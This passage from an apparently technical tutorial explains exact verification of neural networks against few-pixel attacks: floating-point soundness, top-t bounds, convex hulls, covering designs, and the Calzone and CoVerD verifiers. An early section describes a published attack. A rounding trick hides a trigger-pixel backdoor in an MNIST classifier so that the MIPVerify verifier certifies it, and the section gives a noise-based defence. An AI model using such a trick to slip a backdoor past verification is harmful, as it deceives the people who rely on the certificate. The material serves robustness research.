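These images were extremely close to the boundary between robust and non-robust, as few ordinary images are. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. In a few-pixel verifier, the pixel sets that bound propagation can prove safe have a similar margin, though its size varies. The sets that reach the exact solver include those closest to a change of class, where a rounding error is most likely to matter. A false proof for any set invalidates the guarantee for the whole image.

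A malicious designer can do much more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that adds $10^{17}$, $-10^{17}$ and 1. The result is 1 if the two large numbers cancel first, but 0 if the 1 is added before they cancel, because rounding removes it. The deployed network added the 1 last, but the solver's calculation lost it, so MIPVerify missed the resulting attack with all three solvers tested (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

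Zombori and colleagues used this neuron to hide a backdoor in one of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. Whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so brightening it above 0.05 is enough to change any image's classification, and no image is robust even at t = 1. They tested MIPVerify against the other kind of attacker, who may change every pixel by up to 0.1 and can therefore also trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that 4.38 per cent of the test images were vulnerable or misclassified, the same as for the clean network, when the correct figure was 100 per cent.

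Zombori and colleagues defend against the attack by adding random noise to the weights, about one part in a billion, before verification. Accuracy remained at 98.11 per cent. The noise permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the altered networks. In one network where the backdoor still worked, verification detected it on 98.3 per cent of the test images. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible, so the defence does not restore a general guarantee.

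It is tempting to demand a slightly larger margin, such as 0.001 instead of 0. This protects against small rounding errors in an honest network, but Jia and Rinard point out that a designer can scale the scores, and the errors with them, by any factor. They discuss three more rigorous remedies:

- An exact solver works with fractions and does not round. The limits on the neurons must then be exact too, and the proof applies only to a network that also runs without rounding, which the common software libraries do not offer.
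- A conservative solver rounds every bound in the safe direction and allows for the rounding errors of the network. This is more feasible, but the proof holds only for the ways of running the network that it takes into account.
- A quantised network restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

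Quantised networks suit MILP particularly well. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes the networks' integer arithmetic bit for bit, so the program describes the calculation the processor actually performs.

Verifying the floating-point code itself is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. None proved more than 76 properties, and one wrongly declared up to 27 violated properties to be true. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates based on how fast a network's output can change. It found that guarantees proved for real numbers can fail when the network runs in floating point, especially at lower precision, such as 16-bit.

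The soundness theorem for FocusBranch assumes a sound solver, and its proof treats the bounds as inequalities between real numbers. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, so it does not strictly meet that assumption. A "robust" verdict is exact in that the method leaves out no image and relaxes no constraint in its final step, but its certainty depends on the software's numerical accuracy.

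## Bounding every few-pixel change in one pass

The few-pixel ball can consist of trillions of boxes, but the minimum of a linear function over all of them is easy to calculate. For a 784-pixel image and t = 5, this minimum, called the top-t bound, takes one small calculation per pixel and a search for the five lowest results. The bound can be used to set limits on the neurons in the single large MILP that account for the attacker's budget. It also lets bound propagation work on the ball itself instead of the box around it.

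### One contribution per pixel

Take a linear function $g(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ of a grey-scale image, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ again be the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can hold. The function equals its value on the given image plus one contribution from each pixel:

$$g(x) = g(\bar{x}) + \sum_{i=1}^{v} w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i).$$

An unchanged pixel contributes zero. The lowest contribution that pixel $i$ can make is

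$$\Delta_i = \min\{\, w_i(p_i - \bar{x}_i),\; w_i(q_i - \bar{x}_i) \,\}.$$

The pixel makes this contribution at the lowest value in its range if $w_i$ is positive and at the highest value if $w_i$ is negative. $\Delta_i$ is at most zero because the pixel can keep its original value.

In the few-pixel ball, at most t contributions differ from zero, so their sum cannot be lower than the sum of the t lowest $\Delta_i$. An attacker can reach exactly this sum by pushing those t pixels to the harmful ends of their ranges. With the contributions sorted so that $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots$, the minimum is therefore

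$$\min_{x \in B_t(\bar{x})} g(x) = g(\bar{x}) + \Delta_{(1)} + \dots + \Delta_{(t)}.$$

The maximum follows in the same way from the t highest contributions.

In a colour image, the attacker controls all three channels of a chosen pixel, so the verifier first adds the lowest contributions of the three channels for each pixel and then selects the t lowest sums. The order matters if, for example, one pixel can lower the function by 0.6, 1 and 1 through its three channels, and another can lower it by 1.5 through red alone. The second pixel has the most harmful single value, but at t = 1 the attacker does better with the first, which lowers the function by 2.6.

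The neuron from the first section, $n = 2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$, shows how the bound compares with the box. The given image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), each input ranges from −1 to 1, and t = 2. The neuron's value on this image is 3.95, and the lowest contributions of the three inputs are −1.4, −3 and −11.55. The box lets all three inputs change, which gives a lower limit of −12. The top-t bound adds only the two lowest contributions:

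$$3.95 - 3 - 11.55 = -10.6.$$

The upper limit falls from 12 to 9.55. These gains are modest, but they are enough for Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen to prove that the output of this small network is never negative. Replacing the box limits on its neurons with top-t limits raises the lower limit on the output from −1 to 0.05.

### From the first layer to the margin

The neurons of the first layer are linear functions of the pixels, so the formula gives their exact limits. Later neurons depend on the pixels through ReLUs, and the verifier has to construct a linear function for each of them:

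1. Calculate the limits of every first-layer neuron with the top-t formula, and enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines.
2. Write a neuron of the next layer as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. To find its lower limit, replace each output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the formulas of the first-layer neurons. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the neuron's true value anywhere in the ball.
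4. Apply the top-t formula to this function. The upper limit follows in the same way, with the lines exchanged.
5. Continue layer by layer until the margin.

The three-pixel network from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. Its margin is $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)$, and all three pixels are black. At t = 1, the top-t formula gives limits of −1 and 1 for the first ReLU's input and −1 and 0 for the second's. The second ReLU is therefore always off. The upper line of the first is $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + 1)/2$, so

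$$m(x) \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3.$$

The lowest contribution of any single pixel is −0.5, which gives a minimum margin of 0.5. This value is exact, and the MILP solver with box limits needed five linear programs to prove it. At t = 2, the same procedure gives −1, while the true minimum is −0.5. No proof is possible here because an attack exists.

### The convex hull of the ball

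A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The few-pixel ball is not convex. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, consists of all weighted averages of images in the ball. A linear function's value at a weighted average of images is the same weighted average of its values at those images, so its minimum over the hull equals its minimum over the ball. A method that encloses the ball in a convex set therefore cannot bound a linear function more tightly than the top-t bound does.

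Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out what the hull looks like. For each pixel, let $r_i(x)$ be the distance it has moved, divided by the distance from its original value to the end of its range in that direction. An unchanged pixel has $r_i = 0$, and a pixel at either end of its range has $r_i = 1$. The scale can differ between the two directions. An input with the value 0.65 and a range of −1 to 1 has moved halfway at −0.175 and also at 0.825. Their theorem states that

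$$\mathrm{Conv}(B_t(\bar{x})) = D \,\cap\, \Big\{ x : \sum_{i=1}^{v} r_i(x) \le t \Big\}.$$

The second set is an asymmetrically scaled L1 ball. In an ordinary L1 ball, the absolute changes add up to at most a fixed amount. Here, each change is first divided by the most that pixel can change in that direction.

The hull includes many images that the attacker cannot produce. In the three-input example with t = 2, it contains the point where all three inputs have moved halfway, because $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \le 2$. For an MNIST image and t = 1, it contains images where all 784 pixels have moved by 1/784 of the available distance.

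An image in the ball has at most t pixels with $r_i > 0$, and no $r_i$ exceeds 1, so the image lies in both sets on the right. Both sets are convex, so their intersection also contains the hull, which completes one half of the proof.

For the other half, we only need to show that every corner of the intersection belongs to the ball, since every point of the intersection is an average of corners. Suppose a corner had a pixel partway between its original value and the end of its range. If the $r_i$ add up to less than t, this pixel can move slightly in either direction without leaving the intersection. The corner is then the midpoint between two other points of the intersection, which is impossible for a corner. If the $r_i$ add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also be partway, because t is a whole number. Raising one of these two $r_i$ slightly and lowering the other by the same amount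 keeps the total at t, and so does the reverse. The corner is again the midpoint of the two resulting points, which is impossible. Therefore, at every corner, each $r_i$ is 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1.

For colour images, the theorem holds with $r_i$ defined as the largest of the three channels' values. Once one channel has moved by some fraction of its room, the other two can move by the same fraction without increasing $r_i$.

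### The hull inside the MILP

In the large MILP, each pixel's switch $s_i$ scales how far the pixel can change, from not at all at 0 to its full range at 1, and the switches add up to at most t. A solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. The smallest $s_i$ that permits a given value of $x_i$ is then $r_i(x)$. Suitable switches exist if each $r_i$ is at most 1, meaning the image lies in the box $D$, and the $r_i$ add up to at most t. These are the two conditions in the theorem, so the relaxed switches describe the convex hull. The same holds for colour images, because the shared switch must be at least the largest $r$ among the three channels.

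This means that no extra linear constraint on the pixels alone could improve the solver's starting point. Any further gain has to come from the ReLUs or from branching. In the three-pixel example at t = 1, the first linear program returned the image (1, 0, 0), which belongs to the ball, so its wrong margin of −0.33 came entirely from the loose lines around the ReLUs.

### Why volume is a poor guide

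The hull requires both the box and the scaled L1 ball, but with many free pixels the L1 ball alone has almost the same volume. If k pixels are free, the L1 ball has $t^k/k!$ times the volume of the box. To get the volume of the hull, multiply this by

$$\sum_{r=0}^{t-1} (-1)^r \binom{k}{r} \Big(1 - \frac{r}{t}\Big)^k.$$

The volumes of the L1 ball and the hull do not depend on the image. For k = 3 and t = 2, the L1 ball has 133 per cent of the box's volume and the hull has 83 per cent. For k = 20 and t = 2, the L1 ball is only 0.002 per cent larger than the hull, and each has about one 2.3-trillionth of the box's volume.

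The L1 ball nevertheless gives much worse limits. Without the box, nothing prevents the whole budget of t from going into one pixel, which can then move t times as far as its range allows. The minimum of a linear function becomes $g(\bar{x}) + t\,\Delta_{(1)}$. In the three-input example, the third input moves from 0.65 to −2.65, far below its lowest permitted value of −1. The limits compare as follows:

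| Set | Lower limit of $n$ | Upper limit of $n$ | Proves the output is never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 | 12 | No |
| Few-pixel ball or its hull | −10.6 | 9.55 | Yes |
| Scaled L1 ball | −19.15 | 9.95 | No |

A linear function always reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of the L1 ball are long, thin spikes. At t = 2, the part where a given pixel leaves its range is a half-size copy of the whole shape. Halving the lengths of a k-dimensional shape divides its volume by $2^k$, so as k grows the spikes lose nearly all their volume but still reach just as far outside the box. At t = 1, the L1 ball has no such spikes and is identical to the hull.

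### Earlier versions of the bound

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) uses a simpler version. The paper mainly studies attackers who alter one square patch, and includes few-pixel attacks as a preliminary experiment. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it bounds each first-layer neuron by taking the neuron's value on the given image and adding or subtracting the sum of the t largest absolute weights. These bounds are sound but ignore how far each pixel can move before reaching 0 or 1. For $x_1 + x_3 - 1$ on a black image at t = 1, the lower bound is −2, but the true minimum is −1 because black pixels cannot get darker.

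After the first layer, Chiang and colleagues use plain intervals, which do not record that all neurons depend on the same t pixels. Suppose the margin is $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, both pixels are black and t = 1. Each ReLU can reach 1, so plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.5. Bound propagation keeps the expression $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$, whose minimum under the top-t formula is 0.5.

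*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* replaced the plain intervals with linear bounds at every layer. For few-pixel attacks, top-t selection minimises these bounds. For attacks that replace words with synonyms, the paper uses dynamic programming to find the worst replacements. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the top-t formula from grey-scale images with values between 0 and 1 to arbitrary ranges and several channels. Their version also applies to text if the classifier represents each word by its own list of numbers, with words treated as pixels and their numbers as colour channels.

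Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that in earlier work on word substitutions, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) enclosed the convex hull in a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and considered it infeasible to work with the hull itself. The top-t formula avoids this difficulty because it doesn't list the hull's corners.

### Testing the bound on whole images

A single calculation covering every t-pixel change would make splitting unnecessary if its result were usually positive. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this at t = 1, allowing any pixel to change, on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. The complete verifier Calzone had already established which images were robust, so the bound failed on any robust image it left unproved. The neuron counts below come from Deng and colleagues, who used the same networks.

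| Network | Neurons | Robust images | Proved by the top-t bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on attacks | 1,000 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 3,604 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,504 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 3,604 | 75 | 0 |
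| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,504 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,852 | 61 | 0 |

The bound works well on the fully connected network, but it proves no images robust on four of the other seven networks, even though t = 1 is the easiest case. Network size does not fully explain the difference. The small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same number of neurons, yet the bound proves robustness for 57 of 93 robust images on one and none of 75 on the other.

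The top-t formula is exact for linear functions, so the loss of precision must come from the lines that bound the ReLUs. In the three-input neuron, the lower limit of −10.6 requires changes to the second and third inputs, while the upper limit of 9.55 requires changes to the first and second. No single attack can reach both limits, but the upper line has to span the whole interval between them. At the unaltered image, the ReLU returns 3.95 and this line is at 6.9, so the verifier has to allow for an error of nearly 3 even when no input has changed. In a large network, thousands of unstable neurons can add errors of this kind, even though a single changed pixel could never push all of them to their limits at once.

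Convolutional layers pose a further problem because a first-layer neuron with a 3 by 3 filter reads only nine pixels. At t = 5, the five most harmful pixels account for at least five ninths of the change that all nine could cause, so the top-t limits are not much tighter than those of the box. A fully connected neuron reads all 784 pixels, and if they all mattered equally, five of them would account for only 0.6 per cent of the change. Neurons in deeper layers read larger areas, but Deng and colleagues find that the linear functions for convolutional networks still concentrate their weight on few pixels.

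Chiang and colleagues observed the same weakness in networks they trained with their version of the bound. They enlarged the first filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 to tighten the limits, but the convolutional network still did worse than a fully connected one. On MNIST at t = 4, 75.9 per cent of test images were both correctly classified and proven robust for the convolutional network, compared with 90.8 per cent for the fully connected one. On CIFAR-10 at t = 10, the figures were 13.8 and 25.6 per cent.

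### Choosing better lines

Choosing the lines around each ReLU more carefully can reduce the error. The lower line $\lambda n$ is valid for every slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but simple verifiers use a fixed rule to pick either 0 or 1. α-CROWN, a 2021 method included in *auto_LiRPA*, uses gradients to find slopes that raise the final lower limit.

The gain can decide a proof. Take two black pixels, t = 1 and the margin

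$$m(x) = 0.6 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1).$$

The input of the second ReLU is never negative, so this ReLU passes it through unchanged. The first is unstable. Replacing it by its lower line gives

$$m(x) \ge 0.1 + (\lambda - \tfrac{1}{2})(x_1 - x_2).$$

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.4, so the proof fails. With a slope of ½, the pixel terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.1, which is the true minimum.

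A poor choice of slope makes the limit looser but never wrong, so the proof is sound even if the search misses the best slopes. The search takes repeated passes through the network and leaves the upper line unchanged for given limits. α-CROWN also still treats the whole ball as one problem. Deng and colleagues keep the slopes fixed in FocusBranch and note that optimising them could tighten the bound for each subproblem but would require a separate optimisation every time. They left *auto_LiRPA* out of their comparison, so their results do not show how many few-pixel balls α-CROWN could prove by itself.

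### Success with fewer free pixels

The bound becomes more useful if the attacker can choose the t pixels only from a smaller set of k. All other pixels then stay fixed, which narrows the limits throughout the network. If only the first two inputs of the example neuron are free, the upper line at the unaltered image drops from 6.9 to 4.2. The gain depends on which pixels are free. The other two pairs both include the third input, which has the largest weight, and the line drops only to 6.5 or 6.8 for them.

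Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured the effect on three networks, with one image for each. For every set size k from 1 to 200, they drew 500 random sets of pixels and recorded how many they could prove safe for each t from 1 to 6. They compared three versions of GPUPoly, a bound propagation program for graphics processors. The first let all k pixels change at once, as an ordinary box verifier does, the second used the top-t bound, and the third used the scaled L1 ball.

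The top-t bound never had a lower success rate than the box, and its advantage was greatest for small t and large k. This is because the box adds the lowest contributions of all k pixels, while the top-t bound adds only t of them. The two bounds are therefore identical at k = t and differ more as k grows. For every t above 1, the top-t bound also did much better than the L1 ball. At t = 5 and t = 6, even the box did better than the L1 ball, although the box has a far greater volume.

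The extra precision adds little running time. A verifier may call GPUPoly a million times for one image, so even a small delay per call would matter. Each processor thread keeps a short list of the t lowest contributions it has processed, and the program merges these lists in pairs until one remains. To save memory, it stores the contributions with fewer digits than the rest of the calculation uses, which is safe as long as it rounds them in the pessimistic direction. Running times were close to those of the box version and sometimes shorter.

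A higher success rate at large k matters because the number of t-pixel subsets in a set grows much faster than the set itself. A set of 100 pixels contains 161,700 subsets of three pixels, about eight times as many as the 19,600 in a set of 50. For subsets of five pixels, it contains about 36 times as many. A verifier that can prove sets of 100 pixels safe instead of sets of 50 therefore needs far fewer proofs. This is how the top-t bound makes CoVerD about three times faster on its hardest robust images.

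## Covering the pixel subsets with larger sets

A verifier that can prove sets of 50 or 100 pixels safe still has to choose those sets so that every possible choice of t pixels lies within at least one of them. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) built the verifier Calzone around this problem in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*. To their knowledge, it was the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks.

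### One proof for many subsets

Let $K$ be a set of k pixels. Its box neighbourhood contains every image that agrees with the given image outside $K$:

$$D_K = \{\, x \in D : x_i = \bar{x}_i \text{ for every } i \notin K \,\}.$$

If $T$ is a set of $t$ pixels inside $K$, then $D_T$ lies inside $D_K$, because an image that differs from the original only in $T$ also differs from it only in $K$. A network that is robust on $D_K$ is therefore robust on $D_T$. One proof of robustness for a set of 50 pixels covers all 230,300 of its four-pixel subsets.

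The implication does not work in reverse. Take an image of seven black pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and a single rival class with margin

$$m(x) = 2.5 - x_2 - x_4 - x_6.$$

An attacker who can change only two pixels cannot lower the margin below 0.5, so every pair is safe. But if pixels 2, 4 and 6 can all change, the margin can fall to −0.5. A failed test on a large set therefore does not show that an attack within the limit of t pixels exists.

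The sets have to overlap, because dividing the image into separate pieces, the simplest approach, would leave nearly all pixel subsets uncovered. If a 784-pixel image is divided into 16 pieces of 49 pixels, only 6 per cent of all pairs have both pixels in the same piece. For subsets of four pixels, the share is 0.02 per cent.

### Covering designs

A covering design with parameters (v, k, t) is a family of k-element sets, called blocks, taken from v points such that every t-element subset lies inside at least one block. For the verifier, the points are pixels. A small example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven blocks of three:

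{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Seven points form 21 pairs, and each of the seven blocks contains three of them. Since 7 × 3 = 21 and no pair appears twice, every pair lies in exactly one block. A verifier can therefore verify all 21 pairs of pixels in a seven-pixel image with seven successful proofs, one per block.

The same design can cover the pixel pairs of a full-sized image. The 784 pixels split into seven groups of 112, and each block of the Fano plane stands for the union of its three groups. Any two pixels belong to at most two groups, and some block contains both, so seven blocks of 336 pixels cover all 306,936 pairs. However, each proof must now hold while 43 per cent of the image varies freely. An attacker who controls that many pixels can usually turn one digit into another, so these proofs would nearly always fail.

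### The smallest possible number of blocks

The Schönheim bound, published in 1964, is a lower limit on the number of blocks in a covering design. To derive it, pick one point and look only at the blocks that contain it. Every choice of t − 1 other points, together with the chosen one, must lie in one of these blocks. Removing the chosen point from them therefore leaves a covering design with parameters (v − 1, k − 1, t − 1). If $C(v,k,t)$ is the smallest possible number of blocks, each point appears in at least $C(v-1,k-1,t-1)$ of them. Adding up over all v points counts every block k times, so

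$$C(v,k,t) \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{v}{k}\, C(v-1,k-1,t-1) \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives the nested formula

$$C(v,k,t) \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{v}{k} \left\lceil \frac{v-1}{k-1} \cdots \left\lceil \frac{v-t+1}{k-t+1} \right\rceil \cdots \right\rceil \right\rceil.$$

For the Fano plane, v = 7, k = 3 and t = 2. The inner bracket is 6/2 = 3, since each point must be paired with six others and each block containing it covers two of those pairs. The outer bracket is 7/3 × 3 = 7, so a covering needs at least seven blocks.

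For an MNIST image with t = 4 and blocks of 50 pixels, the calculation has four steps, from the inside out:

1. 781/47 = 16.6, which rounds up to 17.
2. 782/48 × 17 = 276.96, which rounds up to 277.
3. 783/49 × 277 = 4,426.3, which rounds up to 4,427.
4. 784/50 × 4,427 = 69,415.4, which rounds up to 69,416.

At least 69,416 blocks are necessary, compared with 15.6 billion subsets of four pixels.

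The bound does not guarantee that a covering of this size exists. For seven points, blocks of four and t = 2, the bound is 4, but the smallest covering has five blocks. Vojtěch Rödl proved in 1985 that if k and t stay fixed while v grows, there are coverings in which the average t-subset lies in only slightly more than one block. His result concerns the limit and does not provide a good covering for 784 pixels. A general method is to keep adding the block that contains the most uncovered subsets, but with 784 pixels and k = 50 there are more than $10^{79}$ blocks to choose from.

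### Calzone's algorithm

Calzone keeps a stack of blocks that it still has to verify, and always takes the block added most recently. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the blocks of a covering design for the whole image on the stack.
2. Take the top block and submit its box neighbourhood to GPUPoly.
3. If GPUPoly proves the box safe, discard the block.
4. If the proof fails and the block has more than t pixels, replace it with a covering design of its own pixels, made of smaller blocks. This step is the refinement.
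5. If the proof fails and the block has exactly t pixels, pass it to the MILP solver. If the solver finds a misclassified image, report the attack and stop. Otherwise, discard the block.
6. When the stack is empty, report that the network is robust.

Calzone fixes the size of the smaller blocks in step 4 before the run starts, using the success rates and running times of sampled blocks.

On the seven-pixel example, six blocks of the Fano plane pass without refinement. Each contains only one of the pixels 2, 4 and 6, so its lowest margin is 1.5. The block {2, 4, 6} fails, and Calzone refines it into {2, 4}, {2, 6} and {4, 6}, which all pass. The proof takes ten queries, while checking every pair directly would take 21. If four of the seven blocks had failed, the proof would have taken 19 queries, and with five failures it would have taken 22.

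GPUPoly returns either "Robust" or "Possibly non-robust", according to its developers' slides, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*. It uses DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation that is more precise than plain interval arithmetic but slower. For a network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons, the slides give the running time as $LN^2$ for intervals and $L^2N^3$ for DeepPoly. Calzone uses GPUPoly despite the slower queries because a more precise test can prove robustness for larger blocks.

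A block can fail this test for three reasons:

- Some change of t pixels inside the block alters the classification.
- The classification changes only if the attacker alters more than t pixels of the block.
- No change inside the block alters the classification, but GPUPoly's bounds are too loose to prove it.

In the seven-pixel example, the block {2, 4, 6} fails because its box allows all three pixels to change, which is more than the attacker may change. Even a perfect verifier would reject this box, so running the exact solver on the box of a large block could produce a misclassified image that the attacker cannot produce. Once a block has only t pixels, the attacker can produce every image in its box, so the solver's answer is conclusive either way. Top-t bounds remove this cause of failure for larger blocks too, because they allow at most t pixels of a block to change.

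Exact solving comes last because it is slow. When Shapira and colleagues compared Calzone with a MILP baseline, the baseline did not scale even to t = 3. Deng and colleagues' single MILP later did better, however, on fully connected networks.

### Why the verdict is correct

Throughout the run, every set of t pixels is either proven safe or inside some block on the stack. This holds at the start because the first blocks form a covering design. When GPUPoly verifies a block, it proves all the t-pixel subsets inside it safe. Refinement replaces a block with smaller blocks that together contain all of its t-pixel subsets. The exact solver either proves the one subset it receives safe or finds an attack, which ends the run.

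When the stack is empty, every subset has been proven. An image with fewer than t changed pixels also lies in the box of some t-pixel set, so the proof covers the whole few-pixel ball. Calzone is therefore sound as long as GPUPoly and the solver are.

The run always ends because refinement replaces a block with finitely many strictly smaller ones, each containing at least t pixels. A chain of refinements therefore has at most v − t steps.

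To show completeness, suppose first that the network is robust. The solver has no attack to find, so the run can end only with an empty stack and the verdict "robust". Now suppose that a set $T$ of t pixels permits an attack. GPUPoly is sound, so it never verifies a block that contains $T$. Calzone refines each such block, and at least one of the smaller blocks contains $T$ again. Unless the solver finds another attack first, $T$ eventually reaches it, and a complete solver will find the attack. The theorems of Deng and colleagues for FocusBranch use similar reasoning, and their framework includes splitting by covering designs alone as a special case.

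Calzone uses a stack, so it follows a failing block down to its smallest parts before moving to the next large block. If the failing block contains an attack, the solver may find it early. FocusBranch lacks this advantage because it works depth by depth.

### Large blocks or small ones

Large blocks are few, but they often fail. Small blocks usually pass, but covering the image with them takes very many. Suppose that t = 4, that all blocks of 25 pixels pass, and that coverings of the whole image have four times as many blocks as the Schönheim bound. Starting with blocks of 25 pixels then takes about 5 million queries. Starting with blocks of 50 takes about 280,000, plus the cost of refining those that fail. Splitting 50 pixels into blocks of 25 takes at least 30 blocks at t = 4, which leads to the following totals:

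| Share of 50-pixel blocks that fail | Total queries, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0.3 million |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 million |
| 50 per cent | 4.5 million |
| 80 per cent | 7.0 million |

The larger blocks stop helping when somewhat more than half of them fail. If a refinement takes 60 blocks instead of 30, this failure rate drops to about 28 per cent. The best block size therefore depends on the network and the image, and an image with a narrow margin may need much smaller blocks than another image of the same digit.

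Refining in several stages matters as much as the starting size. Suppose a block of 50 pixels fails because GPUPoly cannot prove one subset of four pixels safe. Going straight down to four pixels would take 230,300 queries, as many as the block was meant to save. Going from 50 to 25, then to 12, 6 and 4 pixels takes successive coverings of at least 30, 34, 36 and 15 blocks. In the ideal case, the unproven subset lies in only one block of each covering, and Calzone isolates it after 115 queries. Overlaps and coverings larger than the minimum raise this number, but the search still takes far fewer queries than going straight to four pixels.

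Overlap in the first covering also adds work. With 280,000 blocks of 50 pixels, the average subset of four pixels lies in about four blocks, so one difficult subset can make four large blocks fail. The verifier must refine each of them, and unless it stores earlier results, it may send the same four pixels to the exact solver several times.

### The limits of the stored coverings

A covering design depends only on v, k and t, not on the image or the network. Calzone can therefore take its coverings from a database and reuse them for every image. To refine a block of 50 pixels, it takes a stored covering of the numbers 1 to 50 and matches each number with one of the block's pixels.

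According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, the blocks in this database have at most 99 pixels, and a covering has at most ten million blocks. A list of that length is already bulky. If each pixel number takes two bytes, ten million blocks of 50 pixels fill a gigabyte. For 784-pixel images, the stored coverings have on average 4.04 times as many blocks as the Schönheim bound at t = 4, and 8.44 times as many at t = 5. Applying these averages to individual block sizes gives a rough idea of what Calzone has to work with:

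| Pixels per block | Schönheim bound, t = 4 | Estimated blocks, t = 4 | Schönheim bound, t = 5 | Estimated blocks, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,252,299 | 5.1 million | 46,926,446 | 396 million |
| 50 | 69,416 | 280,000 | 1,155,334 | 9.8 million |
| 75 | 13,057 | 53,000 | 142,249 | 1.2 million |
| 99 | 4,625 | 19,000 | 37,775 | 319,000 |

The limit of ten million blocks rules out first coverings with blocks smaller than about 22 pixels at t = 4 and about 50 pixels at t = 5. At t = 5, Calzone must therefore start with blocks of roughly 50 to 99 pixels, even on a network where most blocks of that size fail and must be refined one by one.

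The 99-pixel limit on block size affects the more robust networks. If GPUPoly could prove most 150-pixel blocks safe, the Schönheim bound at t = 4 would drop to 884 blocks, about a fifth of the bound for 99-pixel blocks, but Calzone has no covering with blocks that large.

The ratios of 4.04 and 8.44 overstate the waste, because even the smallest possible coverings may be well above the Schönheim bound. For t = 4, the stored coverings are still, on average, about twice as efficient as a simple construction that divides the image into 56 groups of 14 pixels and uses every union of four groups as a block. Any four pixels belong to at most four groups, so these 56-pixel blocks cover all subsets of four pixels. The construction needs 367,290 blocks, 8.5 times the bound of 43,456.

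If every block passes, a first covering with eight times as many blocks takes about eight times as long to verify. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* identifies the first covering as the largest contributor to the analysis's running time, since later coverings involve at most 99 pixels instead of 784. CoVerD therefore replaces only the first covering, using one derived from finite geometry with blocks of different sizes, and leaves the rest of Calzone's procedure largely unchanged.

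## Building smaller coverings from finite geometry

Finite geometry provides coverings in which nearly every subset of t points lies in exactly one block, so a verifier using them would repeat very little work. But these coverings exist only for certain numbers of points, which do not include the usual image sizes, so CoVerD starts from a geometry with far more points than the image has pixels and deletes the extra points. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* calls the result a covering verification design.

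### Points and blocks

A projective geometry depends on a dimension m and a number q, which must be a prime or a power of a prime. If q is prime, the arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1 and replaces every result by its remainder after division by q. Take all lists of m + 1 such numbers except the list of zeros, and treat two lists as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. Each point then stands for q − 1 lists, so the number of points is

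$$v' = \frac{q^{m+1}-1}{q-1}.$$

A block consists of all points that satisfy m − t + 1 independent linear equations with zero on the right-hand side. The solutions form a t-dimensional space of $q^t$ lists. Leaving out the list of zeros and grouping multiples as before gives

$$k' = \frac{q^t-1}{q-1}$$

points per block. Any t points share a block because t lists span at most t dimensions. If they span exactly t dimensions, only one block contains them all. If they span fewer, several blocks do.

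The Fano plane from the previous section is the case q = 2, m = 2 and t = 2. Its points are the numbers 1 to 7 written with three binary digits, from 001 to 111, and each block consists of the points that satisfy one equation. The points whose first digit is 0 form the block {1, 2, 3}, and those whose last digit is 0 form {2, 4, 6}. The points whose first and last digits add up to an even number form {2, 5, 7}. There are seven such equations and therefore seven blocks.

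Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, give the general number of blocks:

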